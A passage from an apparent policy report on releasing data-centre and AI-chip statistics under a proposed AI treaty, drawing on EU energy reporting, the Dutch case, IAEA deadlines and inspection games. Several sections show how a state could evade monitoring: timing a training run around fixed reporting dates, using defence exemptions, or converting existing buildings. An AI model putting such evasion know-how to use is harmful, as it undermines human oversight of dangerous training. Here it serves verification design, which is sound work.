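Controlled rounding uses an optimisation program to decide whether to round each figure up or down so that the columns still add up. In the invented country, it might raise B to 20,000, although 10,000 is nearer, so that the four figures sum to 100,000. sdcTools rates it as generally the most effective method for tables of counts, because it leaves no mismatch to exploit. The calculation becomes hard for large sets of linked tables, such as those from a census. A table of countries and size bands would be tiny,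 though one that had to stay consistent every quarter for ten years might not be. Company A's published figure would still be 80,000, but because the program can round either way, a reader would know only that the true figure lay between 70,000 and 90,000, a range twice as wide as with ordinary rounding.

### How safe tables leak together

Comparing two releases can reveal information that neither contains alone. Suppose the invented country's total rises from 100,000 to 112,000 in one quarter, and satellite images show that only A opened a new building. The difference of 12,000 is a good estimate of the number of chips inside. Rounding both totals to the nearest 10,000 would make this estimate much less precise, since a published rise from 100,000 to 110,000 could mean a true increase of anything up to 20,000.

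Changing the bands between releases creates a similar problem. In an example from sdcTools, one table shows six men who work under 20 hours a week, and another shows seven who work under 25. Subtraction reveals that one man works between 20 and 24 hours. A secretariat that moved the edge of a size band could single out a data centre in the same way, so it should set the bands early and not change them.

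Companies can also expose another company's figure by publishing their own. If B, C and D told investors how many chips they had, anyone could subtract their 20,000 from the country total to get A's exact holdings. Hundepool and colleagues imagine an industry of 100 companies, 99 of which are on the stock market and must publish their accounts. The industry total would then reveal the hundredth company's figure, and no sensible minimum count would prevent this.

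Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, provides the most instructive real case. It tells investors roughly what share of its data centre sales goes to its biggest customers as a group, usually about half. That figure alone doesn't reveal how much any one of them buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip ownership combines these statements with analysts' estimates of each customer's share and the customers' reported capital spending.

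Epoch used the spending figures as a check. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11 per cent in 2024. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget while Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch raised it to about 13 per cent. Nvidia said that its top five customers accounted for slightly over 50 per cent in the quarter ending in January 2026, and Epoch lowered all five shares until they added up to 53 per cent. Its estimates for 2025 were 21 per cent for Microsoft and about 9 per cent each for Amazon and Google, though it says it is unsure about Amazon and Google. Nvidia's vague remark to investors still led Epoch to change its estimates for five companies, and official country totals would give analysts a much firmer figure to work from.

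### What is already public

Coarsening can hide only what outsiders don't already know. Koopmanschap and Barten used figures in which Epoch AI had located the facilities for only 15 per cent of frontier AI chips, but that number is now out of date. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its public database of 99 named sites covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. The largest of these sites is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. A top band with no upper limit would hide nothing about a site like that, because Epoch AI already reports that it has 1,246 megawatts of power for its computers and chips worth about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

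Outsiders know much less about who uses the chips. Epoch's range for Google DeepMind is wide, at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google does not reveal how it divides its chips between its own researchers and cloud customers. The range for SpaceXAI is only 551,000 to 700,000. Sites below 100 megawatts are also poorly covered. Epoch treats all Chinese owners as a single group, with just over 5 per cent of the world's capacity, not counting smuggled chips.

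The same release would therefore reveal more about some countries than others. Company totals for the United States would mostly confirm what analysts have worked out, but even a reliable national total for China would be new information. Chinese negotiators might reasonably see publishing that total as a larger concession than the United States publishing its company totals.

### Which secrets expire

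An embargo protects information that loses its value with time, such as purchase plans. A competitor that learns of a large chip order in advance can order more itself or try to get ahead in the queue, but the information is of little use once the chips are running. Epoch assumes a lag of about a quarter between the sale of chips and their use, so a one-year embargo would probably prevent most of the damage from disclosure. Similarly, the start date of a training run helps a rival guess when the next model will appear, but is worth little after the developer has released the model.

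A count of chips becomes outdated more gradually. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the current figure is about 1.4 times the figure from three months ago and four times the figure from a year ago. But a rival can correct for steady growth by multiplying the old figure by the expected growth. The embargo then hides only departures from the trend, such as a sudden expansion, though these may be what the company wants to hide.

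Old figures can also help analysts estimate current ones. Epoch has been able to check its model of cooling equipment against a known cooling capacity in only two cases. If the secretariat released exact capacities for hundreds of sites after a year, analysts could use them to refine their methods, then apply those methods to current satellite images. Coarsening the delayed figures would make them less useful for this.

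An embargo protects the location of a data centre less than it protects other kinds of data. The building will stand for decades, so an attacker could still choose targets from a list of addresses published a year late. The address might not stay secret for that year anyway. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and satellites can photograph them from the time the ground is cleared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Permits can also reveal a site's timetable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used permits and construction progress to forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would open its first phase in March 2026 and be complete by September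 2027.

Satellites can't see the chips inside a data centre, so an embargo on their type and number could still keep some information secret at a site whose address everyone knows. Smaller data centres in ordinary buildings are the ones whose addresses may be secret, and a delay only postpones their exposure. If a state wants such an address kept from other members, the secretariat has to leave it out of every release.

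## What has the EU learned from publishing only country totals and size bands?

Since 2024 the European Union has collected figures on individual data centres and published only country totals, averages and counts by size. This is the closest working example of coarsened, delayed release about computing facilities, but it serves energy policy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses the database to track data centres' electricity and water consumption. The EU did not design it to find hidden sites or dangerous training runs, and it would be unfair to judge it on that basis, but an AI monitoring body would probably run into many of the same difficulties.

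### What operators report and what the public sees

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to any data centre whose computing equipment has an installed power of at least 500 kilowatts. By 15 May each year, the operator must report on the previous calendar year. The report includes the site's name, owner, municipality, opening month, installed power, and energy and water use, but not the number of AI chips. Operators also state the type of data centre, but the types describe whose equipment is in the building, not what it computes, so even the Commission can't tell from a report whether a site trains AI models.

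Under Article 5 of the regulation, the Commission sees every report, each member state sees the reports from its own territory, and both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. A government that suspected its neighbour of hiding something could consult only the public tables, whereas under the test-ban treaty it would have the raw recordings. The article also classes the site figures as commercially sensitive under EU laws on access to documents, which gives officials grounds to refuse requests from journalists and residents.

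Annex IV defines five size bands by the installed power of the computing equipment. The last column of the table converts them to numbers of AI chips, at roughly one kilowatt per H100.

| Band | Installed power | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | 100 to 500 kilowatts | 100 to 500 |
| Small | 500 kilowatts to 1 megawatt | 500 to 1,000 |
| Medium | 1 to 2 megawatts | 1,000 to 2,000 |
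| Large | 2 to 10 megawatts | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| Very large | Over 10 megawatts | Over 10,000 |

Four of the five bands cover sites too small to matter much for the largest training runs. The top band starts at 10 megawatts and has no upper limit, so it includes both an 11-megawatt site and one a hundred times larger. A large campus might not appear as a single entry, because operators must report each data centre on a campus separately.

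For each country, the public can see the number of reporting centres, the number in each band, and the totals for installed power, energy and water. The tables also give averages for four measures of efficiency, including power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The Commission publishes an average for a single type of data centre or size band only if that category contains at least three centres.

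This three-centre minimum is much narrower than the rules statistics offices apply. It does not cover national counts, totals or averages. If only one data centre in a country reported, the tables would show its exact power, energy and water use as the national totals. Like any minimum count, the rule also does not account for how much each centre contributes.

### A 100-megawatt site in two countries

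Suppose an AI site with 100 megawatts of installed power opens on 1 January 2027 in one of two invented member states, one small and one large. In the small state, nothing else changes that year. In the large state, total capacity grows by 12 per cent, including the new site. That rate matches the growth in electricity supplied to Dutch data centres in 2025, which *Data centres now use 5% of Dutch electricity, CBS says* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports from the national statistics office.

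| Published figure | Small state, 2026 | Small state, 2027 | Large state, 2026 | Large state, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting centres | 10 | 11 | 300 | 320 |
| Centres over 10 megawatts | 0 | 1 | 40 | 45 |
| Total installed power (megawatts) | 20 | 120 | 2,000 | 2,240 |

In the small state, anyone can subtract 20 from 120 and get the new site's exact capacity. The 2027 table alone would give an approximate figure. If the other ten centres are four small, three medium and three large ones, they have between 11 and 40 megawatts together, which leaves between 80 and 109 for the new site. The country's energy total would also show how heavily the site was used. It would rise by 876 gigawatt-hours if the site drew 100 megawatts all year, and by half that if it stood idle for six months.

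In the large state, the table shows 240 more megawatts and 20 more centres, five of them in the top band. If the other 15 are all in the band from 2 to 10 megawatts, the largest new centre could have anywhere from 18 to 170 megawatts, so a reader could not tell whether a 100-megawatt site had opened. Some of the growth may also have come from existing centres, which would widen the range.

The same rules therefore give the site almost no secrecy in the small state and a lot in the large one. This is the opposite of what AI monitoring needs, because a forbidden training run is more likely in a country with many large data centres than in one with ten small ones.

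The operator's report on 2027 would be due on 15 May 2028, sixteen and a half months after the site opened. The report for a site that opened on the last day of 2027 would be due the same day, only four and a half months after opening. The regulation sets no date for publishing the totals. For the first round, operators had until 15 September 2024 to report on 2023, and the European Commission published its analysis about ten months later, in July 2025. At that pace, the public would learn of the new site in March 2029, more than two years after it opened, which is longer than it can take a company to build one of the largest AI sites from empty land. The Commission's online dashboard might show the totals sooner.

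This delay comes from annual reporting and the time officials need to process the reports, not from a deliberate embargo. Annual reporting also blurs changes within the year, because an operator whose installed power changes must report a weighted average. A site that grew from 100 to 200 megawatts on 1 July would appear in the database at about 150.

### Who reported

All of this assumes that the operator files a report. In the first round, about 770 data centres reported, roughly 36 per cent of those eligible, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Schmidt and Joyner's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026) reports that the Commission considered only 80 per cent of the data they sent accurate and reliable.

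The operators that did not report may be some of the largest. *An E.E.D. update*, by the Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for a fossil-free internet, looks at Germany, the EU's biggest data centre market. About 70 per cent of the companies that should have reported did so, and their centres used 4.6 terawatt-hours in 2023. A German ministry put the sector's consumption in 2024 at 20 terawatt-hours. The foundation concludes that the 30 per cent that did not report account for most of the difference.

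That conclusion is probably too strong. The ministry's estimate includes smaller computer installations, many of which would be below the 500-kilowatt limit. In the first round, operators who had technical trouble measuring their energy use could also leave it out, so some of the gap may come from companies that did report. But a gap of 15 terawatt-hours is hard to explain unless some large sites did not report.

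Gaps on this scale would make the German total unreliable for detecting new sites. A 100-megawatt site running all year would add about 0.9 terawatt-hours. If a few large operators began to comply, the total could rise by more than that even if no new sites had been built.

### Site-by-site publication in the Netherlands

EU rules conflict on whether the public may see figures for single sites. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, the legal basis for the database, requires member states to make operators publish their data, except for trade secrets, but the 2024 regulation requires authorities to keep the same data confidential. What the public can see therefore depends on how each country writes the directive into national law, as the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA) explains. The Netherlands, for example, chose to publish each operator's form on a government website.

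The Uptime Institute's *Shaky start for Europe's EED legislation* (2024) reported that the site had 29 forms covering 69 facilities by early August 2024. A year later, the institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) found reports for 104 data centres, up from 80 in the first round. Estimates of the country's total range from 184 to 289. The 27 per cent of reporting facilities that gave no figures for energy use had 48 per cent of the reported floor space, so they were on average about two and a half times as large as the rest.

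Microsoft and Google were among the operators that sent the Dutch enterprise agency, RVO, blank forms or no data at all about their sites, according to Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume?*. When members of parliament asked why, the climate minister answered that the companies had done what the government asked, because its website and forms had told operators that they could leave out confidential figures. The answer appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), a record of written parliamentary questions. But the EU regulation required operators to report all the figures, including confidential ones, and only barred officials from publishing them.

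The minister's answer shows that the Commission did not receive the figures that Dutch operators left out, as the forms allowed. Green Web Foundation had assumed that the Commission still received whatever operators withheld from the public. A rule meant to limit release had ended up limiting collection, so officials did not have the missing figures either. From 2026, Dutch operators must report everything and mark what is confidential. The government will treat a blank form as a failure to report, send a warning, and then threaten a fine that grows until the operator complies.

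In July 2026 RVO published figures that included Microsoft's site at Middenmeer, north of Amsterdam. The site used 1.17 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to NL Times' *Microsoft data center uses 1% of all Dutch electricity* (2026). That is an average of 134 megawatts, and about a fifth of the electricity used by the country's roughly 200 data centres. The EU tables would show only that the site was above 10 megawatts. RVO also published its figure within seven months of the end of the year it covered, while the Commission took more than eighteen months to publish its analysis of 2023. Google considers the consumption of its two Dutch sites competitively sensitive and still withholds it, according to DutchReview's *1% of the Netherlands’ electricity is used up by Microsoft’s data centre* (2026).

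Swertz (2026), in a presentation on Dutch data centre statistics, blames the low response in 2024 partly on the publication of individual forms and partly on the lack of an obligation. There is only weak evidence that publication deterred operators from reporting. The 80 Dutch centres in the first round were between 28 and 43 per cent of the estimated total, which is close to the EU's 36 per cent. This comparison is rough because the Dutch estimates may include centres too small to have to report. Publication seems a better explanation for the blank energy figures than for the missing reports, but the government's forms had also invited operators to leave those figures blank.

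The Dutch authorities could also learn how much electricity data centres use from grid operators, who know what their customers consume. The minister said that the grid operators' data, together with aggregate figures, were good enough for planning the network. An AI monitoring body could ask for the same records to check what data centre operators declare and to find large consumers whose operators never filed a report.

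### The dispute over the secrecy clause

The Commission's first draft of the regulation, from December 2023, provided for publication in aggregated form but had no clause declaring all site-level data confidential. Schmidt and Joyner, writing for the journalism group Investigate Europe, report that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, both proposed such a clause to the Commission in early 2024, in identical words. The final text of March 2024 contained it almost word for word. Early in 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they had to keep the data on individual centres confidential.

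Both proposals gave commercial interest as the reason. Microsoft told the reporters that it supports greater transparency but wants to protect confidential business information, and DigitalEurope didn't respond. The Commission said confidentiality had always been part of its plan. According to people close to the matter, its officials also feared operators would stop reporting if the figures for each site became public, even though the law requires them to report.

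That fear is a serious one for an AI treaty, because a state that dislikes the terms can stay out. Nearly two thirds of the eligible centres were missing from the EU's database even though the EU had promised secrecy, so secrecy alone is not enough to make operators report. This doesn't show that publication would have been harmless. The first round was new to everyone, and some operators may have stayed away because nobody was enforcing the rules.

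Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could breach the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection, instead of presuming that everything does. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May 2026 asking it to delete the clause, which they called "unlawful" in the accompanying email. *Datacenters halen hun neus op voor milieuwetgeving* (Joop) reports that Dutch journalists have since used the convention's procedures to request the figures that data centres withhold.

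An AI monitoring body could face similar requests. Electricity use affects the environment whatever the reason for measuring it, so a promise of secrecy in an AI treaty might conflict with commitments its European members have already made.

### Labels for individual sites

On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme that would give every reporting data centre a public label, like the energy label on a refrigerator (European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026)). The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had two months to examine the scheme before it could enter into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Counted from the announcement, that period ended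 on 21 November, but in early December it was still unclear whether either had objected or asked for more time.

Under the March draft of the scheme, a label would name the data centre and its operator and give the region, opening month and size band (European Commission, *Annexes to the Delegated Act*, 2026). It would also grade the site's energy and water efficiency from A to G and state how much of its energy was renewable. A revised draft in July added nuclear energy, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). The label would not give the site's megawatts or its energy use in kilowatt-hours. Under the March draft, everything not on the label stays confidential.

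In the small state of the earlier example, the label would attach a name to the 100 megawatts that anyone can already calculate from the country totals. In the large state, readers would learn that a particular company had opened a site of more than 10 megawatts in a particular region. They wouldn't know how much larger it was, but they would know which region to search with satellites.

Labels could also expose operators that don't report. At present the public sees only how many centres reported, so it can't tell which ones are missing. If every centre that reported had a label, anyone could search satellite images and building permits for large sites without one. An AI monitoring body could do the same by publishing the names of declared sites and keeping their figures secret. This would work only for sites whose existence is no secret, and a state that feared attacks on its data centres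 might refuse to let even those be named.

The labels would still be based on what operators declare. Linklaters notes that a review due by the end of 2028 will consider whether to have some of the data certified or audited.

The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) exempts data centres that exclusively support a member state's defence and civil protection, and the July draft kept an exemption for them. Their operators would not have to report even in confidence, so the sites would be missing from the Commission's files as well as the public tables. The loss may be small for energy statistics, but an AI agreement with the same exemption would let a government hide a forbidden training run from the secretariat by moving it to a military data centre.

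## How late can data arrive and still stop a training run?

An annual schedule like the EU's is adequate for energy statistics, but a treaty body that wants to stop a forbidden training run has to base its reporting deadlines on how long the run takes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sets its deadlines the same way.

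### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA bases its goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material it holds into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes the state has already built and tested the necessary facilities and made all the non-nuclear parts. It also assumes roughly enough material for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives both the conversion times and the detection goals.

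| Material | Time to convert | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

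These goals determine how often inspectors visit. For plutonium metal, the goal is three to four times the conversion time, so a state could have the metal parts ready before the inspectors were due. The conversion time excludes transport and final assembly, which gives the inspectors a little longer, but the goal also makes no allowance for the time governments need to react to an alarm. Presumably states would not have accepted weekly inspections, or the agency could not have paid for them. An AI treaty could involve a similar compromise, with the deadline least adequate for the most dangerous material.

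The IAEA may allow itself more time in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary keeps the same conversion times but treats detection time as a planning estimate of how long inspectors have to notice a step toward a bomb. An AI secretariat could also set deadlines state by state, since a country with 5,000 chips needs far longer for a large training run than one with a million.

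### How long an AI violation takes

The AI equivalent of conversion time depends on what a state already has when it decides to cheat. A state that has chips but nowhere to run them needs the longest. Large sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to get from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). The Chinese company Envision completed the first 120 megawatts of a campus in Inner Mongolia within a year, according to Linford's *China built an AI campus's first phase* (2026), which draws on a site visit by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

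The fastest case is xAI's first cluster in Memphis. The company installed 100,000 chips in 122 days and doubled that number in another 92, according to Sacra's *xAI's Colossus GPU Advantage*. It used an existing factory, so no cleared land or new building shell was visible to satellites at the start, and a state in a hurry could do the same.

Construction of a new data centre usually provides more warning. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed, and notes that low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days. Anyone watching the site would have around five months to ask what the building was for before training could begin.

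Once the chips are running, the state needs only enough time to finish training. Epoch AI lists training times for 13 models that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft. The times range from 14 days for Meta's Movie Gen Video to 180 days for Falcon-180B, with a median of 90 days. GPT-4 took 95 days and Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that training runs for the leading language models lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year after 2020. It expects runs to stop lengthening once they reach about nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait and start with improved chips and algorithms. A government trying to finish before inspectors arrive would instead make the run as short as it could.

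Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 shows how short a large training run can be. *MAI-1*, a set of technical notes on the company's models, infers from Microsoft's report that the main stage of training took 510 hours, or about 21 days, on 8,192 chips. The model uses 35 billion parameters at a time and learned from 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the MIRI limit. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the finished model, after further training, as competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 across a wide range of benchmarks. Baker and colleagues designed their verification scheme for jobs that use thousands of chips for multiple months, so Microsoft's run used enough chips to qualify but was too short.

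The table shows the shortest possible run for each threshold and number of chips, if the chips sustain 40 per cent of the H100's peak speed. The last column is for a cluster about the size of Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's database.

| Size of run | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours | 28 minutes |
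| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 5 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 293 days | 29 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 293 days | 20 days |

The shortest times are underestimates, because developers can't spread a small run over a million chips without wasting much of the chips' capacity. But even if the true times were ten times longer, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the MIRI draft's limit within three days, too soon for any periodic report to prevent it. Enforcing a limit this low requires either approval before the run starts, which the draft requires, or equipment that blocks unapproved runs. The same site would need most of a year to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit that Koopmanschap and Barten found among the proposed bans, so reports would have time to arrive.

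Later training, in which a developer improves or redirects an existing model, can be quicker still. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports about a week of later training for a model with 7 billion parameters, and *When2Think* (2026) reports about 60 hours on two H100s for a model of the same size. These are small research models. The largest later-training job for Microsoft's model used 4,096 chips to generate practice answers and another 768 to update the parameters, and companies rarely publish how long such jobs last. A state that holds a nearly finished model resembles one that holds plutonium metal. Reports could hardly arrive in time, so inspectors would have to keep track of the model itself.

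### The timing condition

Whether a report can stop a run depends on five lengths of time. The example uses a 100-day run, which is close to the length of the GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra runs. The values for d and R are assumptions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Length of the run | 100 days |
| d | Days of activity within one reporting period before the run stands out in the data | 10 days |
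| P | Reporting period | 90 days |
| E | Embargo | 30 days |
| R | Response time, from the release of the data until the run stops | 14 days |

E is zero if the secretariat receives the data at once and can raise the alarm itself.

In the worst case, the run starts slightly less than d days before a reporting period closes. That period's data don't reveal it, so the first data that do come from the next period, which closes almost d + P days after the run began. The embargo then adds E days and the response R days. States can be certain of stopping the run only if

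d + P + E + R ≤ T.

A run that starts on a random date will often do so at a worse moment for the violator. The first revealing period then closes between d and d + P days after the start, and every day in that range is equally likely. To leave time for the embargo and the response, it must close by day T − E − R. The chance of this is

(T − R − E − d) / P,

which counts as 0 if the result is negative and as 1 if it is above 1.

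With quarterly data and a 30-day embargo, the chance of a timely release is (100 − 14 − 30 − 10) / 90, or about 51 per cent. For comparison, the IAEA's sampling plans for nuclear material use a detection probability of 90 per cent for a high level and 20 per cent for a low one. Monthly data with a 10-day embargo always arrive in time, because 10 + 30 + 10 + 14 is 64 days, which leaves 36 to spare. Annual data due in mid-May, as in the EU, are always too late, because the wait from the end of December is about 135 days, longer than the whole run.

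Annual data can still reveal construction in time. If a state needed two years to build a site and 100 days to train a model there, the worst-case total of 10 + 365 + 135 + 14 = 524 days would be well within the 830 days available. If it instead converted a factory in 122 days, as xAI did, construction and training would take only 222 days, and the chance of a timely release would fall to 17 per cent.

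More frequent reports help more than a shorter embargo. Without any embargo, quarterly data would arrive in time for 84 per cent of 100-day runs, but not all of them, because the worst case is 10 + 90 + 14 = 114 days. Monthly data would always arrive in time, even with the 30-day embargo, because the worst case would be 84 days. A company could therefore keep its figures secret for a month, provided it reported every month.

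Shorter runs quickly use up the allowance. The table keeps d at 10 days and R at 14.

| Length of run | Quarterly data, 30-day embargo | Monthly data, 10-day embargo | Weekly data, no embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | Always in time | Always in time | Always in time |
| 100 days | 51% | Always in time | Always in time |
| 60 days | 7% | 87% | Always in time |
| 45 days | Never in time | 37% | Always in time |
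| 30 days | Never in time | Never in time | 86% |
| 21 days | Never in time | Never in time | Never in time |

For a run as short as Microsoft's 21 days, even instant reports would be too late, because noticing the run and responding would take 24 days. If three days of activity were enough to reveal the run and states could respond in two days, weekly reports would work and would leave room for a nine-day embargo. Each day cut from the response time allows the embargo to be a day longer, so agreeing in advance on who orders a halt, and on what evidence, could make longer embargoes possible. Getting inspectors to a declared site within 12 hours, as the MIRI draft suggests, would also help, though a government could use up two weeks just by denying everything.

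Even a warning that meets the condition may come too late, because a run doesn't have to finish to be useful. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds. If inspectors halted a 100-day run on day 95, the state would still have a nearly finished model that it could complete elsewhere. If the aim were to stop the run by its halfway point, T would be 50 days instead of 100, and the chance that quarterly data with a 30-day embargo would meet the condition would drop from 51 per cent to zero.

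### Fixed or random dates

A state that knows the reporting calendar would time its run around it. If it starts a 100-day run on 23 March, the run has been active for only nine days when the quarter ends, one too few to stand out. The next quarter closes on 30 June, but the run ends on 1 July and the secretariat does not release the data until 30 July. The quarterly schedule therefore has no chance of stopping a run timed this way, compared with 51 per cent for a run that starts on a random date.

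Mathematicians have studied this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector chooses when to visit and an operator who wants to break the rules tries to maximise the time between the start of the violation and its discovery. Diamond's *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982) covers the case in which the operator can't see the inspections. In the simplest version, the inspector makes one surprise visit during the year and a scheduled visit at the end. If the surprise visit always came at mid-year, the operator could start on 1 January or just after the visit and go undetected for half a year either way. The inspector does better to draw the date at random from the first 63 per cent of the year, with later dates more likely. The expected delay is then at most 1/e of a year, about 134 days instead of 183, whatever start date the operator chooses.

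Surprise inspections help less if the operator can see when the inspector visits. In *Playing for time*, Avenhaus and Canty (2005) study a sequential game, in which the two sides can act in turn during the year. Suppose the inspector visits once, and the operator tosses a coin to decide whether to start on 1 January or immediately after the visit. The expected delay before detection is the average of the time before the visit and the time after it, which is half a year whatever the date of the visit. The inspector therefore gains nothing by choosing the date at random, and with several visits the best plan is to space them evenly. In another paper on such games, Avenhaus stresses how sensitive the best strategy is to the assumptions.

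For AI monitoring, it therefore matters whether operators can tell when the secretariat is checking. If sensors send readings continuously, its staff can examine a randomly chosen week of readings without the operators knowing. Operators know exactly when the last check took place if they had to compile a report for it or saw inspectors arrive.

These games measure the average delay, but a warning can stop a training run only if it comes in time. Random closing dates for reporting periods are therefore more useful than the sequential game suggests. Suppose each period had a 1 in 90 chance of closing on any given day, however long it had already lasted. The average period would still be about 90 days, but a state could not find a safe date to start a run. With a 30-day embargo, the data would arrive in time for about 40 per cent of 100-day runs, compared with none if the state could time its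 runs around a fixed calendar.

But randomness would make a good schedule worse. Fixed monthly reports with a 10-day embargo always arrive in time to stop a 100-day run. If the gaps between reports were random in the same way, some would last much longer than 30 days, and the secretariat would miss more than one run in ten. Random dates are therefore useful mainly when states refuse to report often enough. They would also be awkward for operators, who would have to be ready to hand over their data on any day.

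### Stopping the release, or proving the breach

If a warning comes too late to stop the run, it may still come in time to stop the model's release. Developers usually spend weeks or months on further training and tests before they put a model to use. If W is the number of days between the end of the run and the first use, the condition becomes

d + P + E + R ≤ T + W.

A treaty could lengthen W by requiring developers to wait. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait for models that advance the frontier, according to *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

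Both articles criticise the proposal for slowing AI progress too little. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by about one, because research would continue with the best model already in use. A waiting period would also help monitoring by giving slow data time to arrive. With a 60-day wait after a 100-day run, quarterly data with a 30-day embargo would always arrive in time, because they take at most 144 days and 160 would be available. A 14-day wait would raise the chance of their arriving in time from 51 to 67 per cent.

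This works only for developers who obey the waiting rule. It could catch a company that had misjudged the size of its run, or a state that disputed whether the rules applied. A government that had hidden a forbidden run would not wait, and could start using the model inside its own laboratories without releasing it publicly. Stopping the use of a model is also harder than stopping its training, because inspectors can shut down a run by switching off the chips in a known building, but a finished model is a set of files that people can copy and move.

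Data can arrive much later and still help prove a past breach, as long as the evidence survives. For the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, operators would have to keep their logs until the data are released and investigators have had time to ask questions. With quarterly data, a 30-day embargo and a 90-day investigation, that means at least 210 days. With annual data, a run in January 2027 would first appear in a report due in mid-May 2028, and an operator who deleted logs after a year would have destroyed the evidence by then.

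The longer it takes to prove a violation, the less a penalty may matter. A state that used a forbidden model for a year could have built a better one by the time other states agreed on sanctions.

### How fast the figures go stale

Even when old figures can still prove a breach, they may no longer describe the industry accurately. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024, and the record for power every 10 months since mid-2024.

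The abilities of AI systems have grown faster still. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures them by how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with 50% success. Globaia, using METR's data up to April 2026, estimated that this length doubles every 129 days. In November METR reported a shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

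| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in one month | Growth in three months | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the largest site | 10 months | 1.07 times | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 7 months | 1.10 times | 1.3 times | 3.3 times |
| Length of task that AI agents complete | 3.6 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 10 times |

A chip count from the last day of a quarter, released after 30 days, is one month old when it appears and four months old when the next count replaces it. If a site grew as fast as the record, its computing capacity would be 1.1 to 1.5 times the latest published figure. That may be close enough to check a chip register. An evaluation of what AI agents can do goes out of date faster. If the secretariat released it after a year, the newest agents could complete tasks ten times as long as those in the report.

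Individual sites also grow in jumps. xAI doubled its first cluster in 92 days, about the length of one quarterly reporting period. A state could install 100,000 chips soon after one count and start a training run on them before the next.

Growth also affects the timing condition, because it shortens the time needed to reach any given level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, though the true factor could be anywhere from two to six. The computing capacity of the largest site also grows by a factor of 3.3 each year. At these rates, a model that takes 100 days to train at the largest site today would take about 10 days at the largest site a year from now.

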